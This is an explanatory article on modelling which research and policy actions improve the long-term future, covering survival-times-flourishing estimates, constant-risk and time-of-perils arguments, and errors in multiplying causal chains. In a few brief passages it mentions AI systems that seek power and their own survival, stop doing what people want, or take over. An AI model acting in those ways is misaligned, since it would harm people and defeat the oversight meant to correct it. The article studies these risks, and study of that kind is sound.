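# Opportunity modelling: judging which research and policy directions could improve the long-term future

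## What an opportunity model is

An opportunity model is an explicit account, in words or numbers, of how an action now could improve the long-term future, by how much, at what cost and with what possible harm. People build these models to help a funder, researcher or government judge which use of this year's money and staff would most improve the long-term future, after accounting for the risks. "Long-term" usually means centuries at least, and in some of the literature it means the whole remaining history of humanity and whatever descends from it.

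"Opportunity modelling" is not a standard name, and the practice has several others. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, places it within macrostrategy. The guide says there is "no single agreed term" and that the work overlaps heavily with what researchers used to call global priorities research. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines macrostrategy as the study of how present-day actions may influence the long-term future of humanity. The field is small. 80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens of people do such work full-time on questions about AI, and two Oxford centres that did much of the early thinking, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, have closed.

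An opportunity model has five parts. In a hypothetical example, a government considers paying for a new telescope to look for asteroids on course for Earth.

1. The baseline is what the modeller expects to happen if nobody takes the action. Existing telescopes go on searching and find some of the dangerous asteroids anyway.
2. The action is a definite thing to do: this much money, for this instrument, starting in this year. "Planetary defence" is too vague to model.
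3. The causal chain is the series of steps from the action to its effect. The telescope has to spot an object that the others would have missed, and spot it early. Somebody then has to launch a mission to deflect it, and the mission has to work.
4. The value of the outcomes is how much better the world is if the asteroid misses than if it hits. For an asteroid large enough to end civilisation, that includes everything people would have gone on to do.
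5. The costs include money and the astronomers' time, and also any harm. Equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth could in principle push one towards it.

The baseline is probably the easiest part to forget. If another agency would build the same telescope two years later, the government is buying two years of earlier warning, which may be worth much less than a telescope. Modellers often split the value part into the chance that humanity survives and how good the future is if it does, as in *Better Futures* from Forethought, a research group concerned with very rapid AI progress. Some modellers put a figure on every part and compare benefit with cost, which makes the result a cost-effectiveness model, while others use only words.

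Expected value connects the causal chain to the value of its possible outcomes. It is the average of those values, each weighted by the outcome's probability. For example, a project might have a 70 per cent chance of adding 10 units of value and a 30 per cent chance of destroying 20. Its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so it is hardly worth doing even though it will probably do good. If the chance of harm rose from 30 to 35 per cent, the expected value would fall to −0.5.

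The 70 and the 30 could come from several sources. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that an expected value always depends on a particular set of probabilities, which might be the modeller's own degrees of belief, the probabilities that the modeller's evidence supports, or objective chances in the world. Nobody can look up the objective chance that a treaty will hold for a century, so in practice modellers work with belief and evidence, and two careful people can put different numbers into the same model.

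### Threats and responses

A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about, or a "story" of how a risk plays out, as *Threat Models (AI)* puts it on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Rohin Shah defines the term more strictly for AI in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides giving his personal views. He combines a development model, which explains how people come to build a very powerful AI system, with a risk model, which explains how that system leads to existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe means human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value.

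Shah illustrates the purpose of each half with an example that lacks it. In one familiar story, a machine maximises some quantity and therefore seeks power, resources and its own survival. The story suggests remedies, such as building systems that optimise only mildly, but without a development model Shah can't say how likely such a machine is. Large language models are a plausible route to powerful AI, but without a risk model he has no idea what to fix.

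His own threat model has both halves. Developers train neural networks on diverse tasks until the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for instance because of a pandemic, and the system adapts competently but stops doing what people want. From this he can derive things to work on, such as checking which concepts a network has learned and making a system fall back on a safe policy in unfamiliar conditions. He adds that the field does not yet have compelling examples of such models. *Solving the Right Problem*, a review project by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, starts from a related complaint, that nobody has compiled a consolidated overview of how researchers have modelled existential risk from AI.

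A good threat model is useful for building an opportunity model because it lists the steps that an action might interrupt, but it does not show how valuable interrupting them would be. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* notes that accurate threat models of AI do not by themselves settle whether reducing the risk should be a priority, since that also depends on how the work compares with other causes.

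The two rankings can differ widely, as a made-up example shows. Threat A has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and threat B has a 1 per cent chance. A fund has 100 million dollars to spend. Nobody has much idea what would help with A, and spending the money on it would lower its probability by 0.01 percentage points (a fall from 10 per cent to 9 per cent is one percentage point). Engineers already have a remedy for B that lacks only funding, and the same money would lower its probability by 0.2 points. The money would therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe twenty times as much if spent on B, even though A is ten times as likely.

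The two differ in tractability, meaning how much of a problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) also advises researchers to consider tractability, because further work has less expected impact on problems where they can hardly make progress. The size of a threat still matters because it limits what any response could achieve. Spending on B can remove at most one percentage point of risk, while A has ten to remove, and research that made A tractable could be worth more than either project.

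A list of threats also leaves out some actions. A project might change neither probability but make the future half a per cent better if humanity survives. With survival at roughly 89 per cent, that is worth about 0.45 per cent of the value of a surviving future, against 0.2 per cent for the work on B. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda gives a reason to take such gains seriously. If AI causes lock-in, where certain features of a society persist for an extremely long time, an improvement that looks small at the time could add up to a very large one. One could redescribe any missed gain as a threat, but someone who starts by listing disasters is unlikely to come across it.

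Responses can also do damage. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the academic study of existential risk, uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that the field recommends measures that are net harmful to humanity, and rates that risk as high at present. Whether or not that rating is right, a threat model doesn't cover this risk, because it describes the threat and not the effects of responding to it. An opportunity model therefore includes possible harm as one of its five parts.

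### Two early papers

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) works through what is in effect an early opportunity model twice, with opposite results. He first estimates what is lost by delaying space settlement while the energy of burning stars goes unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that advanced technology could get 10⁴² computer operations a second out of each, and that 10¹⁷ operations a second are enough to run a human mind. The supercluster could then support about 10³⁸ lives a century, and every second of delay in settling it loses about 10²⁹ of them. If only biological humans count, at 10¹⁰ per star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ potential lives a second. His argument needs these figures to be huge, but not exact. On this reckoning, bringing advanced technology forward by a single second would do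 more good than almost anything else a philanthropist could do.

He then considers the possibility of never getting there at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The rough figure follows if the settled future lasts a billion years at a steady level of value, since one percent of that is ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one in a billion. On this argument, a utilitarian should prioritize developing technology safely over developing it quickly.

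The model's advice depends on its assumptions about value, even when the facts about stars and risks stay the same. Bostrom assumes that value adds up across people and that later lives count for about as much as earlier ones, though he thinks his conclusion would survive some loosening of both assumptions. He also tries a "person-affecting" view, on which our duties are mainly to people who exist now or who will exist anyway. On this view, extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. That is a terrible loss, but it is comparable to the losses from world poverty and disease and no longer outweighs everything else. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that some people now living could survive to enjoy the settled universe, the stakes for them may be astronomical again. Speed then matters alongside safety, because they have to live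 long enough to see it.

According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, later writers typically use the paper's title phrase for the value lost if expansion into space fails or is flawed, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost through delay. A bigger problem for funders is that the paper contains almost no causal chain. Bostrom calculates how much delay a given reduction in risk would justify, but he names no action that would reduce the risk even slightly.

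In the other early paper, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) widened the range of outcomes while trying to repair the definition of existential catastrophe. They thought extinction alone was too narrow, because a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever overthrow would ruin the future long before its last subjects died. Bostrom had covered that case in later work by including the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. But his definition has trouble with a regime that people have a slight chance of escaping. Excluding the regime's seizure of power would leave out exactly the kind of event people should try to prevent, but if it counts as a catastrophe and people later escape, the loss was not permanent.

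Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the regime counts as a catastrophe from the day it takes power, and losing the last hope of escape later would be another. Greaves ends up close to this view. She rejects reading "potential" as the value of the best future still possible, because a regime with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown would leave that value unchanged. She also suggests that requiring permanence may be useful, since otherwise a brief period of astronomical suffering would count as an existential catastrophe even if normal life resumed afterwards.

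A definition in terms of expected value can also cover gains. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential eucatastrophe as an event after which expected value is much greater than before, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably one. They call the chance of such an event existential hope. They suggest that while some people work on averting specific threats, others are already pursuing existential hope by steering towards a world that is well prepared for whatever comes.

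Greaves finds this last connection obscure, since good preparation might consist entirely of avoiding disasters. She argues in abstract terms that the two aims often coincide, which a numerical example can illustrate. Suppose the future is worth 100 if some good development happens, 10 if it doesn't, and 0 if humanity dies out at once. If the development has a 50 per cent chance of happening, the expected value is 55, which rises by 45 if it happens and falls by 45 if it doesn't. Making the development likelier therefore both raises existential hope and lowers existential risk. If the chance is 95 per cent, the expected value is 95.5. Success then adds only 4.5 while failure takes away 85.5, so the work looks like plain prevention.

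The label matters less for choosing what to do than whether anyone can shift the odds. Greaves says that whether eucatastrophes are worth pursuing depends on whether plausible ones exist and on how much people can do, at what cost, to make them more likely. She leaves the question open. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) accepts the same test for efforts to improve the future if humanity survives, saying that the case for them "stands or falls" with how compelling the concrete actions are. It proposes some actions but warns that nobody has yet vetted them deeply.

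## Estimating how much value is at stake

An opportunity model needs an estimate of how much value is at stake. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) offers one of the simplest, treating the expected value of the future as roughly S × F. Survival, S, is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens this century. Flourishing, F, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

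### Survival times flourishing

The expected value of the future is the chance that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe times the value of the future if it does, plus the chance of a catastrophe times the value that remains after one. MacAskill and Trammell set the value of extinction at zero and count as catastrophes only events that practically guarantee a future worth almost nothing, so the second term is close to zero and can be ignored.

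The survival term splits in two, because humanity could survive this century and die out in a later one. If nearly all the value lies in the very distant future, a civilisation that lasts a few more centuries adds next to nothing, and only futures that last something like a billion years count. This gives three factors: the chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving all the later ones, and the value of the future if both happen. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change the second. It therefore multiplies the value of every option by the same constant, so they can drop it without changing the ranking, which leaves S × F.

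MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, works through an example with S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, which he says are close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.08 on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. Removing all existential risk this century would raise S to 1 and the value to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise F to 1 and the value to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing the risk entirely. The gap is narrower for small changes, where an extra percentage point of F adds 0.008 and an extra point of S adds 0.001.

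These ratios depend heavily on the starting point. The table adds three other pairs of values that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable.

| S | F | Gain from full survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

Nobody has measured F, and a low estimate depends mostly on how good one thinks the best feasible future could be. MacAskill thinks that a society like ours, but without its glaring flaws and with plenty of everything people now want, might still fall radically short of that future. Someone who thought such a society had half of all attainable value, and expected humanity to reach that state, would put F at 0.5. With S still at 0.8, the ratio would fall from 36 to 4.

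The assumption that failure is worth nothing is also questionable. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if humans alone died out, and they give about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no life from Earth did. Either possibility makes human extinction a smaller loss. They also admit that their boundary puts some AI takeovers and human coups under S and others under F, depending on how much value is left afterwards. Futures with astronomical amounts of suffering also come under F, and if F were negative, raising S would do harm.

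People using the product may also be tempted to change one number while holding the other fixed, which can mislead if the two are correlated. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. Average flourishing is 10 per cent and average risk is 20 per cent, as before. But 95 per cent of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world. A project that averts a catastrophe has therefore very probably saved a badly run world, and expected flourishing in the world it saves is only 1.9 per cent. An extra percentage point of survival is then worth about a fifth of what the simple multiplication suggests.

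MacAskill and Trammell, who give this example, also mention one effect in the other direction. If a given amount of computing power can support far more intelligence than people now realise, AI takeover becomes more likely, but so does a very valuable future for those who avoid it. They think the first effect is stronger but say this is debatable.

### Length, population and quality

F is one number for everything that happens after this century, so it doesn't show separately how long the future lasts, how many people live in it and how well they live. In *The expected value of the long-term future*, Sittler (2018) separates these factors. For each period t, he multiplies the probability P(t) that humanity reaches it, the expected number N(t) of beings who matter morally, and the average value Q(t) of their lives. The value of the future is the sum of these products over all periods.

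Treating population (N) and quality of life (Q) as separate factors lets the modeller distinguish early extinction from a permanent dictatorship, which lowers Q, and from a failure to spread beyond Earth, which keeps N small. This matters when people disagree about ethics. If one project doubled the population and another doubled the quality of life, they might raise the value of the future (F) equally, but someone who cares only about average wellbeing would fund only the second. Sittler's model simplifies by treating population and quality of life as independent. He notes that advanced technology could well raise both, and that settling many star systems could both increase the population and reduce the risk of extinction.

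In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the future as a curve. Its height is the value of humanity at each moment, and the area under it is the total value of the future. This works only if value can be added up and assigned to particular times, which rules out some theories, such as one that judges history by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Unlike many economists, Ord doesn't discount value merely because it comes later.

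In his summary of the chapter, Ord names four idealised ways of changing the curve. A gain raises it by a fixed amount at every moment, and an enhancement raises it by a fixed proportion. An advancement is a burst of progress that leaves humanity permanently ahead of schedule, while a speed-up makes progress permanently faster. A toy future of ten centuries shows how they differ. Its value rises by 1 each century, from 1 in the first to 10 in the tenth, for a total of 55, and would keep rising at that rate if humanity lasted longer.

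| Change | Effect on the toy future | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Every century is better by 1 | 65 |
| Enhancement | Every century is better by 10 per cent | 60.5 |
| Advancement, same end date | Everything except the end comes a century sooner | 65 |
| Advancement, earlier end | Everything, including the end, comes a century sooner | 54 |
| Speed-up, same end date | Progress runs twice as fast for ten centuries | 105 |
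| Speed-up, earlier end | The same history fits into five centuries | 27.5 |

In S × F, each of these appears as a change in F, but the formula doesn't show what determines the size of that change. Suppose the toy future levelled off at 10 and lasted ten centuries longer. The gain would add 20, twice as much as before, but the advancement would add only 9, because it replaces a poor century at the start with one more good century at the end. The value of an enhancement, or of a reduction in existential risk, grows with both the length and the height of the future.

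The end date matters even more for the advancement, which is worth 10 if the end date stays fixed and −1 if it moves too. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord concludes that people know too little about how advancing progress affects the end date for the usual argument for faster progress to hold as it stands. He suggests either learning more about this or trying to speed up some kinds of progress relative to others.

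### Why later risk matters

The value of surviving this century depends on how long humanity would last afterwards. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same, r, in every century. The expected number of further centuries is then (1 − r)/r, or about 1/r if r is small. In Sittler's examples, a risk of 50 per cent a century gives one expected further century, and a risk of 1 per cent gives 99.

Suppose someone completely removes this century's risk, r, and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by r, and surviving it is worth 1/r expected centuries, counting this one. The gain is therefore r × 1/r = 1 expected century, whatever the value of r. If the risk is high, there is a lot to prevent but the expected future is short, and if it is low, the expected future is long but there is little to prevent. In unpublished notes that Sittler quotes, Ord says that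 "there is no sweet spot between these extremes."

Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that existential risk pessimism undermines the belief that the best available ways of reducing the risk have astronomical value. Existential risk pessimism is the view that the risk this century is very high, say 20 per cent. People often hold both beliefs, and usually take the pessimism as support for the astronomical value.

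On the constant-risk model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f centuries of human life at today's value. Halving a 20 per cent risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2 per cent risk. The same absolute cut is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2 per cent, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20 per cent. A project that lowers the risk by a trillionth has an expected value of a trillionth of a century, which may well be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty.

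Thorstad tries several ways to recover the astronomical figure, such as assuming that later centuries will be better or more populous than this one. If each century's value grows in proportion to time, and the risk is 20 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 present centuries. If it grows with the cube, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction, the cut is worth 60.5, which is large but not astronomical. Square growth yields almost 50,000 centuries if the risk is only 0.2 per cent, but pessimists can't use that figure because they think the risk is much higher.

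An action today might also lower the risk in every later century. Permanently cutting the risk per century by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, is worth only five-ninths of a century. Even a permanent cut of nine-tenths, to 2 per cent, is worth 45 centuries.

The argument is also a problem for S × F. An S of 0.8 means a 20 per cent risk this century. If that risk continued, the chance of lasting another hundred centuries would be about one in five billion. The billion-year futures that MacAskill and Trammell keep in their derivation would practically never happen, and nearly all the expected value would lie in the shorter futures that they drop. So their model, too, works only if risk falls a long way after this century.

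A short future limits the value of both safety work and improving the quality of the future, so none of this makes safety the worse use of money. Thorstad expects the value of other long-term projects to fall in the same way. With four expected centuries ahead, making every one of them a tenth better is worth 0.4 of a century, while cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1. Both gains are small compared with Bostrom's scenario of a settled supercluster.

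One reply to Thorstad is that nobody knows the annual risk, r. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, starts from 0.1 per cent a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Someone who gave equal weight to 0.1 and 0.01 per cent would average expected futures of 1,000 and 10,000 years. The result is 5,500 years, equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.018 per cent, so the lower risk estimate has more influence on the average. The critique concludes that reducing any particular existential risk could be much more valuable than Thorstad's models suggest.

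But uncertainty about how dangerous the world is raises the value of only some kinds of action. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of a century to the expected future whether the world is dangerous or safe, so the uncertainty doesn't change the value of that action. It raises the value only if the action removes about as many percentage points of risk in a safe world as in a dangerous one, even though a safe world has far fewer to remove.

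### The time of perils

A stronger reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought a young technological civilisation passes through a "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned how to avoid doing so. If humanity gets through, the risk drops and stays low.

Thorstad accepts that this could restore the astronomical value and works out what it would take. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent ever after, which makes the safe period worth 999 expected centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points. Humanity then has to survive the other dangerous century, with a probability of 0.8. The gain is about 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, or 16 centuries. (Thorstad's prose gives 160 for this case, but his formula and table both give 16.)

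The figure drops quickly if the assumptions weaken. It is 2.8 centuries if the perils last for ten centuries and 0.1 if they last for fifty, because humanity would then almost certainly die out before reaching safety, whatever anyone did now. If the perils last for two centuries, it is 1.6 with a later risk of 1 per cent and 160 with a later risk of 0.01 per cent. So the reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk then stays very low for a very long time.

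Whether that is plausible depends on where the danger comes from, and Sittler describes two possibilities. If a few causes such as war and pandemics account for most of the risk, a civilisation that has lasted a thousand centuries has probably dealt with them, and its later risk should be low. If the danger comes instead from new inventions, any of which could be fatal, even a one-in-a-million risk per century would make surviving for a billion years almost impossible. Inventions might run out, but if a civilisation first had to survive 500 technologies with a 1 per cent risk each, its chance of getting that far would still be under 1 per cent.

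Thorstad examines three reasons to expect that humanity will become safe and finds them all too weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser. He replies that uniting the world's countries, for example, would give a large country at most about twenty times as many people to protect, since several countries already have at least 5 per cent of the world's population. That might make safety twenty times as important to its government, but the pessimist's argument needs a much larger change.

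Another reason is wealth. Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model implies that richer societies should spend more on safety, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available, but he objects that most pessimists blame technology for the danger, while in the model it comes from consumption. The model also describes what societies would do if they allocated resources optimally, and pessimists complain that today's societies don't.

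The third reason is that settlements on other planets would protect humanity from a disaster on any one planet. They would help against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence or a determined group with an engineered virus.

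He leaves out the argument that AI itself will end the dangerous period, which Bernard (2023) takes up in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. According to this argument, the main present danger is AI that pursues its own goals against human interests. If people instead build AI that shares their aims, it will deal with that danger and all the others.

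Bernard breaks the story into 18 premises. Some are about the present danger, for example that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI. Others are that safe AI would be capable enough to handle pandemics and wars, would prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, would stay safe indefinitely and would never fall under the control of people with bad intentions. The future also has to be large and good, for animals and any digital minds as well as for humans, and value has to add up across people without much discounting of later lives.

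If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, the whole story would have a probability of 0.00038 per cent. At 75 per cent each, the probability would be 0.56 per cent. Bernard warns readers not to take these figures seriously. The premises are placeholders, some may be unnecessary, and many are correlated, since an AI that could stop an engineered pandemic could probably stop a dangerous AI too. The result is also extremely sensitive to the inputs, rising to about 15 per cent if each premise has a 90 per cent chance. The exercise still shows how much has to go right, including several things that people who quote a single probability for the time of perils may not have thought about.

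Even so, a low probability doesn't defeat an argument from expected value. In the version with two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.01 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If that version has a 1 per cent chance of being right, it alone adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value, sixteen times what the constant-risk model gives. The disagreement is then partly about whether a 1 per cent chance of an enormous future should decide what people do. Bernard says that anyone relying on this case alone must be comfortable with letting such a small chance decide, and that theories of choice which penalise risk or play down small probabilities would give the case less weight.

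### Can anyone raise flourishing?

MacAskill and Trammell say that if their case for work on flourishing fails, it is probably because of tractability. They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, which roughly cancel. They also think the problem is about 100 times larger, so multiplying the three estimates would put flourishing far ahead. They claim only that work on flourishing is at least comparable to work on survival, and MacAskill says he isn't confident in a stronger claim because he has doubts about tractability.

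Neglect and intractability may have the same cause. People don't want to die, so Americans would collectively pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed all of them, based on the value the US government puts on preventing a death. Hardly anyone cares as much about how people will use distant galaxies, which explains why so few work on the question but also suggests that winning support will be hard. Problems like this also have fewer technical fixes. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic on its own, but rights for digital minds need laws and perhaps treaties.

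MacAskill and Trammell, by contrast, argue that tractability varies less than people expect. If doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves a tenth of it, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. They think few problems are that intractable unless nobody can think of any way to make progress on them. They put more weight on experience than on this argument. A decade ago they were very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, but since then research and new organisations have produced dozens of places to work or donate. That precedent is encouraging, though it is clearer evidence that a field can absorb money and talent than of how much the field has lowered the risk.

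Manheim (2025, *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*) thinks that reducing existential risk and improving the future after survival are different kinds of problem. Researchers know the likely sources of existential risk and have some idea how to reduce them, if only by not causing them. Improving the future after survival means steering an open-ended set of societies over centuries, with little historical evidence about what works. He suspects that most interventions would help in some futures and harm in others, and that nobody can say which futures are more likely.

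Nick Laing, who mostly agreed with him, commented on his post with a list of deliberate changes that did make the world better, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and the ban on poison gas. People achieved these changes by reforming laws and norms in their own time, and Laing would rather fund more of that than anything whose benefits appear only later. The examples are good evidence that campaigns can change a society, but none is more than a few centuries old, so they can't show that such changes last for thousands of years.

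Tyler John argued that AI could let people today have a lasting influence on the future. If people build powerful agents with stable, well-understood goals, and those agents go on to determine what happens, then choosing their goals now shapes the future predictably. Manheim answered that giving AI the right goals is AI alignment, which most people already count as preventing existential risk. Derek Shiller extended John's argument beyond AI, saying that people will get better at designing institutions that perpetuate themselves as technology improves. Earlier attempts to steer the future failed partly because successors drifted from the founders' aims, and better institutions might prevent this.

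MacAskill develops this idea at length in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on what happened early on. He expects the variance in the future's value, or how widely the possibilities spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. In a forum post, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better ...?*, he lists developments that could settle the future's course this century. AI might enforce institutions indefinitely, or a small group might take over the world. People might settle space, design new kinds of beings, alter themselves in lasting ways or stop dying of old age. He isn't very confident that any of this will happen, but thinks it likely enough to make steering it very valuable.

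If he is right, Manheim's point about drifting societies is much weaker, because some of the drifting would stop. Manheim's worry about which way an intervention pushes remains. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to the series, similarly objects that narrowing the range of possible futures needn't change their expected value. Immortality would certainly shape the future, but immortal rulers might hold on to their mistakes forever or learn from them over centuries. A permanent seizure of world power by a small group is easier to judge in advance, since it removes most people's chance to correct the group's mistakes. Preventing one is probably the best candidate for work that deliberately raises F, although a bad enough regime would count as an existential catastrophe, and preventing it would then raise S instead.

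## Tracing an action to its effect on the long-term future

Believing that survival matters enormously, or that a seizure of world power would be a disaster, isn't enough to judge whether a particular grant would help. The model also needs a causal chain from the grant to its effect on the long-term future. Suppose a funder is considering spending 10 million dollars on tools that would let governments check whether other countries are keeping an agreement about AI, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a system. The programme and all its figures are illustrative, but people do propose agreements that would need such tools. Forethought suggests that China might let the United States develop the most powerful AI first. The US would have to credibly promise to share the benefits and respect Chinese sovereignty, and compliance would have to be verifiable, perhaps by tracking computing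 hardware or researchers.

### From the grant to the outcome

The modeller starts with the grant and works forward. The grant pays engineers, who build prototypes, some of which pass their tests. This works for three or four steps but then becomes difficult, because a tested prototype can have almost any outcome, including never being used.

So the modeller also works back from the outcome the funder wants, a lower probability of existential catastrophe. Just before that outcome, some developer has to hold back from a dangerous step, which it does because its government has signed an agreement. The government keeps to the agreement because it can see that its rivals are doing the same. For that to happen, governments have to attempt an agreement, and inspectors need tools they trust by the time negotiators want them.

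Both lines of reasoning lead to the tools. Working back also reveals a problem the engineers might never have considered. They could do everything right and still achieve nothing if no government wants an agreement.

The modeller then writes down each link and gives it a figure, assuming every time that the links above it have held.

| Link | Figure | Assuming that |
|---|---|---|
| Governments attempt an agreement | 0.3 | The world is as it looks today |
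| Usable tools arrive in time | 0.2 | Governments attempt an agreement |
| Nobody else would have built them | 0.5 | Governments attempt an agreement and the programme delivers |
| The tools cut the risk of catastrophe | 1 percentage point | All of the above |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, so the programme has a 3 per cent chance of making a difference. If it does, the risk falls by one percentage point, so the expected reduction is 0.03 percentage points for 10 million dollars. To convert this to value, the modeller multiplies it by flourishing, F. With MacAskill's figure of 0.1, the programme is worth 0.0003 × 0.1 = 0.00003 on the scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. This estimate does not subtract any harm the tools might do, and each input could be wrong by a wide margin.

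The one-point cut in risk is itself an average, because an agreement could collapse despite good tools or hold without them. If the tools raised its chance of holding from 40 to 50 per cent, and an agreement that held cut the risk by ten points, the tools would reduce the risk by a tenth of ten points, or one point, on average.

The 0.5 for nobody else building the tools accounts for the baseline. Owen Cotton-Barratt points out that if one group doesn't do a piece of research, somebody else usually does it later. The modeller should therefore ask whether anyone else would have the tools ready before the negotiations. A second team two years behind would make the programme almost redundant if the negotiations start in ten years, but would make no difference if they start next year.

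### Where chains go wrong

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, which gives at most a 2 per cent chance of passing all six. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses the case to illustrate several mistakes people make when multiplying a string of probabilities. It says a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. Silver probably went wrong in the later stages, where he should have imagined a world in which Trump had already won several times and asked how such a candidate would do next.

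The same mistake is easy to make with the verification tools. The 0.2 is the chance that they arrive in time if governments are attempting an agreement, since those governments would presumably make the engineers' work easier. If nobody is attempting one, the chance might be only 0.05. The average over both cases is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.095. A modeller who asked how likely usable tools are, without specifying that governments are attempting an agreement, would use that average and underestimate the benefit by about half.

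Ignoring dependence between the steps can also make a plan look better than it is. If governments want an agreement, other people also have reason to build the tools, so the chance that nobody else would build them might be 0.8 overall but only 0.5 in that case. With unconditional figures throughout, the chain gives 0.3 × 0.095 × 0.8, or about 0.023, instead of 0.03. The two mistakes partly cancel, but only by luck. Multiplying by F at the end has the same weakness, because a world saved by a well-policed agreement may have better or worse prospects than the average surviving world.

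Another mistake is to leave out alternative routes to success. Trump won so many delegates that he never faced the contested convention in Silver's last stage. The verification tools could also help in ways that the table omits. Suppose governments attempt no agreement (0.7), but the tools arrive anyway (0.05), nobody else would have built them (0.9), and AI companies use them to check one another's promises, which cuts the risk by 0.1 points. This second route adds 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1, about 0.003 points, a tenth of the main benefit. The tools might also make governments more willing to negotiate, an effect missing from the chain.

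The third mistake is to keep adding links. Most people hesitate to give any step a probability above about 80 per cent, and ten steps at 80 per cent multiply to about 11 per cent. A sceptic can split "usable tools arrive in time" into hiring, design, testing, security review, approval and delivery, give each a cautious-sounding figure, and make the programme look hopeless without learning anything new about it. Splitting a link can't change its real probability. If the pieces multiply to 0.05 and the direct estimate was 0.2, at least one estimate is wrong, and the modeller should find out which before using either.

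The multiplication rule is a theorem of probability, provided that each figure is conditional on the ones before it, so errors come from the inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky's conclusion, quoted by Arbital, that people should give up the method altogether therefore seems too strong. People who skip the calculation are also prone to error. In a 1974 passage quoted by Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the probability of a single step and don't adjust far enough. For example, most people are surprised that a machine with 200 parts that are each 99 per cent reliable will work only about 13 per cent of the time. Kahneman also reports that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen, which may be why they forget alternative routes.

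A short chain with one link for each thing that could separately go wrong is probably the best compromise. It also helps to have a supporter of the plan look for missing routes and a critic look for missing links.

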